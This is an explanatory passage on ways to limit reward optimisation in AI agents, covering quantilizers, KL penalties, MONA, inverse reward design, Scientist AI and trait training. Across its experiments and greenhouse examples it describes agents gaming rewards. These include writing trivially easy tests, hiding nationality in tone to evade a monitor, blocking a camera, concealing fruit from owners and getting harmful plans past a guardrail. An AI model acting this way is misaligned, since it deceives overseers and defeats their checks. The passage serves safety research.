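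The drawback of a quantilizer is that it optimises very little. To draw from the top 1% of a language model's answers, a program has to generate about 100 of them, which gives 6.6 bits of selection. Each further bit doubles the number of answers needed. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that a bigger model trained for longer would probably outperform one that uses its computing power this way.

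Best-of-n selection has almost the same guarantee, because the chance that an action appears among n samples is at most n times its original chance. So a team that already picks the best of 20 answers from a model it trusts multiplies any risk by at most 20.

### KL penalties

Developers of language models more often use the KL penalty, which subtracts a multiple β of the KL divergence from the reward. The policy that scores best after this subtraction has a simple form:

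new probability ∝ original probability × e^(reward / β)

Suppose the original policy holds up a photograph on one day in a million, and β is 1. If the photograph earns 10 more reward than honest work, the new policy uses it on about 2% of days, and if it earns 20 more, on 99.8% of days. The penalty therefore works only against tricks whose extra reward is small compared with β.

If designers cap the reward so that it always lies between 0 and M, the penalty guarantees that no action becomes more than e^(M/β) times as likely as it was before optimisation. Setting β to M/4.6 limits this factor to 100, the same limit as a quantilizer with q at 1%. However, the cap gives the same reward to all results that would otherwise score above M, even when some are better than others.

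Without a cap on how much more likely each action can become, a low KL divergence still allows a huge increase in the probability of a rare action. In the heavy-tailed examples, the trick went from one in a billion to one in 100. A quantilizer with q at 1% can make an action at most 100 times more likely, so the same trick could reach at most one in ten million.

A further problem concerns the original policy itself. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that developers measure the distance from a model that imitates people, not from the people. Their argument has four steps:

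1. In a new situation, a careful imitator does not know what people would do, so it gives some probability to actions that people would never take.
2. An optimiser can make those actions much more likely.
3. Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward tend to have short descriptions, such as "do whatever raises the count".
4. A careful imitator gives more probability to behaviour with a short description.

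In the greenhouse, an imitator might have learned from years of records in which the temperature outside never passed 45°C. Those records fit two explanations equally well. One is that growers always behave as they have so far, and the other is that they do so only until the first day above 45°C, then do whatever maximises the count. If the second explanation takes 30 more bits to write down, an imitator that halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit gives it about a billionth of the first one's weight. More records of ordinary days don't change this ratio.

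A policy that always made the switch on the first such day would have a KL divergence of about 20.8 from the imitator, however long the season lasted afterwards. A stricter limit of 4.6 would still let a policy make the switch about 25% of the time. A quantilizer with q at 1% has the same KL divergence of 4.6, but it could make the switch at most once in ten million cases. This is because KL divergence limits an average over all outcomes, while a quantilizer limits each action separately.

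Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this for an ideal imitator that no computer could run. They also tested the idea on Mixtral, an openly available language model. The agent played a teacher in a conversation and earned reward when another model rated the student's replies as positive. It had a total KL budget for the whole conversation, measured from Mixtral as it was before this training. With a budget of 20, the agent learned to send empty messages. The student's replies were then empty too, and each was rated neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The agent used most of its budget in the first few exchanges. After that, staying silent used almost none, because the original Mixtral assigned high probability to the pattern continuing.

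With a KL budget of 10, the agent also used silence, with moderate success. A KL divergence of 10 corresponds to behaviour that occurs about once in 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would behave like this. GPT-3.5 rated the untrained model's teaching better than the budget-20 agent's in 89% of pairs of transcripts. In longer conversations with the same budget, the agent was silent at least as often. Developers should therefore limit the total KL divergence over a whole task, rather than per word.

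The experiment supports the claims about imitators and optimisers, but not the claim that policies with nearly maximum reward have short descriptions. The policy of staying silent was simple here for reasons unrelated to its score.

Cohen and colleagues suggest a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps every plausible explanation of how the trusted person behaves and assigns each action the lowest probability any of them gives it. If three explanations give watering at dawn probabilities of 90%, 80% and 70%, and watering at dusk 10%, 20% and 30%, the imitator uses 70% for dawn and 10% for dusk. In the remaining 20% of cases, it asks a person for help. As long as the true explanation is among those it keeps, a system that stays close to this imitator stays at least as close to the real person. No one yet knows how to build a practical version, and the person has to remain available to help.

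### Short horizons

Another approach is to shorten the period over which the agent earns reward, without changing how strongly it optimises. This could help because, in the earlier calculation about testing the camera, the fewer days the agent had left, the surer it had to be of the picture hypothesis before a test was worthwhile.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), an earlier proposal from Cohen and Hutter's group, takes this to an extreme. The agent works in a sealed room with a human operator and maximises only the reward from the current session. Opening the door ends the session, so nothing the agent arranges outside can increase that reward. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the agent eventually reaches human-level intelligence and has no incentive to gain power outside the room. It offers only informal arguments about the agent's behaviour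 before then, and the design is not practical to build. The agent could still influence the operator during the session. The design might suit a system that gives advice, but not one that has to tend plants for months.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, designed a method for longer tasks. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training strengthens an action for all the reward that follows it. MONA strengthens it only for

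immediate reward + approval

where the approval is an overseer's judgment, made without seeing what happens next, of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still carry out long plans, but the foresight comes from the overseer.

Suppose the greenhouse agent could lose 1 point on Monday by moving a tall pot to block the owners' view of the crates, then gain 20 points over the week by hiding soft fruit. Ordinary training reinforces moving the pot because the total is 19 points higher. Under MONA, moving the pot only loses a point because the owners see no reason to approve of it, and they don't need to guess what the agent was planning.

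Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three settings, using the same feedback for both:

- **Writing tests.** A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. It scored well by its own tests and badly on hidden ones. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests and better on the hidden ones.
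- **Loan applications.** A model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then decided using only the rewritten version. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in its tone, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality did not catch this. The MONA model made decisions that did not depend on nationality.
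- **A camera and two boxes.** On a small grid, an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and the episode ended when a camera saw this happen. Agents that planned far enough ahead used one box to block the camera and then pushed both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one.

The loan experiment is the most worrying for ordinary training, because the model learned to hide information without anybody suggesting how. In one run, the researchers mistakenly rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary model still hid nationality in the tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training, so the monitor did little to cause the hiding.

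MONA removes the reward for setting up a trick in advance, but not for a trick that takes only one step. The programming model could still write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. The greenhouse agent could still hide soft fruit in one afternoon, or earn reward by persuading the owners that a bad action is good. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately, and combining MONA with other ways of improving evaluation.

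The approval must also not depend on what actually happens. In another version of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model finished the task, and the score for its decision served as the approval. The trained model again learned to encode nationality in its tone, and the fixed copy responded to it. Asking outside forecasters to predict the final reward could fail in the same way, because they might notice the trick and correctly forecast a high score. The safest approval is based on whether the action would help the overseer finish the task, which rules out anything the overseer couldn't continue. Farquhar and colleagues expect that judging how useful the action looks, assuming the agent carries on, will often be a better compromise.

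*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, prefers shortening an agent's horizon over weakening its optimisation in general. It argues that weaker optimisation would degrade the agent's planning and execution everywhere, which is too great a loss, while a short horizon leaves performance over short periods intact. The comparison is fair for long tasks, but a single large decision has no horizon to shorten, and a quantilizer would still help there.

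### Uncertainty about the reward

Designers could also build an agent that treats its reward as evidence of what they want instead of as the goal itself. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed this in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). Their agent assumes that the designers wrote a reward that works in the situations they had in mind:

P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

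In one example, the designers wrote a reward for a robot that crosses grass and dirt, and forgot that other maps might contain lava. A robot that took the reward literally drove through the lava. A robot that was uncertain about the intended reward inferred that the designers would have written the same one whether lava was harmless or terrible, so the fact that it didn't mention lava was no evidence that lava was safe. This robot planned for the worst of the plausible rewards and drove around the lava.

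Suppose the greenhouse owners wrote the reward before they installed a sprayer, and the agent could now use the sprayer to dye green tomatoes red. The agent considers two possible true rewards:

| Plan | If the owners want red objects in the picture | If the owners want sound fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Pick ripe fruit | 100 | 100 |
| Dye green fruit | 400 | −50 |

The agent plans for the worst case, so it picks ripe fruit for a reward of 100 rather than risk −50 by using the dye. Uncertainty alone would not have stopped it from dyeing. If it had given sound fruit a 10% probability and maximised the average, it would have chosen dyeing, with an average reward of 355.

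The method fails if the designers leave the right reward off the list. If the only candidates were "red objects in the picture" and "large red objects in the picture", dyeing would score highest under both, so uncertainty about which was right would not deter the agent. Complaints from the owners might not help, because an agent learns from a complaint only if one candidate explains it better than another. A very long list causes the opposite problem, because almost any plan would be terrible under some conceivable reward. An agent that plans for the worst case would then do nothing, or ask the owners about everything.

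### Changing what people build

Some researchers would rather avoid building reward maximisers than try to limit them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a *Scientist AI* that has no goals and takes no actions. One part produces explanations of the data, and another uses them to give probabilities for possible answers to questions. The system would consider all the plausible explanations instead of relying on one, so it should become less confident where they disagree. More computing power would make its answers more accurate without giving it goals.

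A forecaster like this becomes part of an optimiser again if someone asks it to score ten million greenhouse plans and carries out the highest-scoring one. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail that blocks another agent's action when the predicted probability of harm is too high. If the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in 10,000, an agent that submits 10,000 different harmful plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The designers would therefore have to investigate rejected plans and limit how many plans an agent can submit.

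Steven Byrnes expects people to build powerful reward maximisers anyway, so he wants many more researchers to work on what the reward should be. He thinks that rewarding only visible behaviour teaches an agent not to get caught. Human motives seem to work differently, since people can feel guilty about things nobody will ever discover. Byrnes therefore suggests studying rewards that depend partly on what an agent is thinking. Designers would need a reliable way to read those thoughts, and training would tend to favour thoughts that fool whatever method they used. Google's accidental penalty on a model's written reasoning shows how this could go wrong. Research on reward functions has not yet produced a guarantee or a tested design for a very capable agent, but it addresses the cause of the problem for systems that learn from reward alone.

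OpenAI has tested a much more immediate approach, rewarding good character directly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and care about risks. A language model wrote realistic conversations that put each trait under pressure, with criteria for judging the response. In one, a manager wants to update the software on 620 working robots within 50 minutes, just to make their lights brighter for a visitor. The researchers replaced 5% of a normal reinforcement learning mixture with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one that had the same amount of ordinary training.

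| Measure | Ordinary training | With trait training |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the trained traits | 0.406 | 0.607 |
| Refusals on alignment tests | 13.2% | 23.9% |
| Refusals in everyday conversations | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 71.5% | 76.2% |
| Realistic software tasks | 23.4% | 30.5% |

The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment and benefit, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The differences were statistically significant on 30 tests where it improved and three where it got worse. The extra refusals explain only part of the improvement, because the model also did better on 19 of 20 tests when Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only questions that both models answered.

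Two comparisons make the result more convincing. When the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement, so the reward made the difference. When they used only conversations about health, the model still did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. One of these tests measured cheating on programming tasks that no honest program could pass. The score, where higher means less cheating, rose from 0.14 to 0.40, which is a large gain but still leaves plenty of cheating.

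On 16 tests drawn from real use of OpenAI's products, the average gain was 3.6 points. A model could show this pattern if it behaves better partly because it recognises a test, though the tests also differ in other ways. The trait-trained model also kept more of its good behaviour when prompted to give bad medical advice.

Trait training does not limit optimisation. It adds a better reward to the training mixture and depends on the effect spreading to situations the mixture doesn't cover. A model that seeks reward would also learn to be truthful wherever it expects a grader to reward truthfulness. These tests don't distinguish that from real honesty, although the belief test on OpenAI's o3 could. The method also starts from a model that has learned about honesty from human text, so there is no reason to expect it to work on a system that starts without that knowledge.

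### Losing the good surprises

The general objection to limits is that keeping a system near familiar behaviour also rules out solutions nobody would have thought of, which are what people want powerful learners for. AlphaGo's move 37 shows how large the loss can be. Google put the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000, so a quantilizer over human moves with q at 1% would play it at most 1% of the time, even if it was the best move. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because the move's value surprised the experts who would have had to approve it. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes people could still mostly detect and correct.

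Many tasks need much less than the maximum, though. If the greenhouse owners have orders for 70 kg a week and any surplus would rot, they would gain nothing extra from an agent that produced 90 kg. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) considers agents that aim to meet set targets on several measures instead of maximising one.

A modest target does not by itself make the method safe. An agent told to produce at least 70 kg might build a maximiser, as MIRI points out, since maximising is an effective way to reach any minimum. Combining the target with a trusted source of plans helps. If 16% of growers' plans reach 70 kg, the agent can draw at random from those plans, which is the same as a quantilizer with q at 16%. Any risk then rises by a factor of at most about six. With a 90 kg target, only about one plan in 740 would qualify, and the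 factor would be 740. The designers can therefore calculate how much each increase in the target raises the limit on risk.

For some tasks the trusted source would almost never succeed. Almost no attempt by a mathematician would prove the Riemann hypothesis, so a quantilizer that samples from such attempts would be useless. But Lean can check a proof exactly, and strong optimisation does little harm if the system can only write proofs and can't reach other computers. The limitation is most serious for open-ended problems that people have failed to solve and whose solutions they can't check, such as planning a long-term economic strategy. Someone who wants an extraordinary answer to one of these has to accept more risk or wait for better ways to judge it.

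A limit also works only if nobody undoes it. If a customer runs a quantilizer a thousand times with q set to 1% and keeps the highest-scoring result, a rare action can become up to 100,000 times as likely as it was under the source. Someone who downloads a model can train away the effects of its KL penalty or its good character. The limit therefore has to cover the last step that selects for reward, and whoever controls that step has to be willing to give up some performance even though competitors may not.

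| Limit | Design it suits | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | A single large decision for which good records of human choices exist | How often the trusted source does harm, and whether anyone selects again among the outputs |
| KL penalty | A language model with a capped reward | The total KL divergence over a whole task, and how the original model behaves in new situations |
| Boxed agent with short sessions | A system that only gives advice | What the agent could persuade its operator to do |
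| MONA | A long task made of steps that people can judge | Whether one step could do serious harm, and whether approval depends on results |
| Uncertainty about the reward | A task whose possible goals the designers can list | Whether the list includes the right one |
| Scientist AI | Research questions, or screening another agent's actions | Whether anyone searches for answers or actions that score well |
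| New kinds of reward function | An agent that learns from reward alone | What the agent would do if it maximised the reward ruthlessly, since nobody has a proven design |
| Trait training | A general assistant that first learned from human text | Cheating and refusals on the actual task |
| Confinement without a limit on search | Proofs and other results that a program can check exactly | The exact statement, and every action open to the system |
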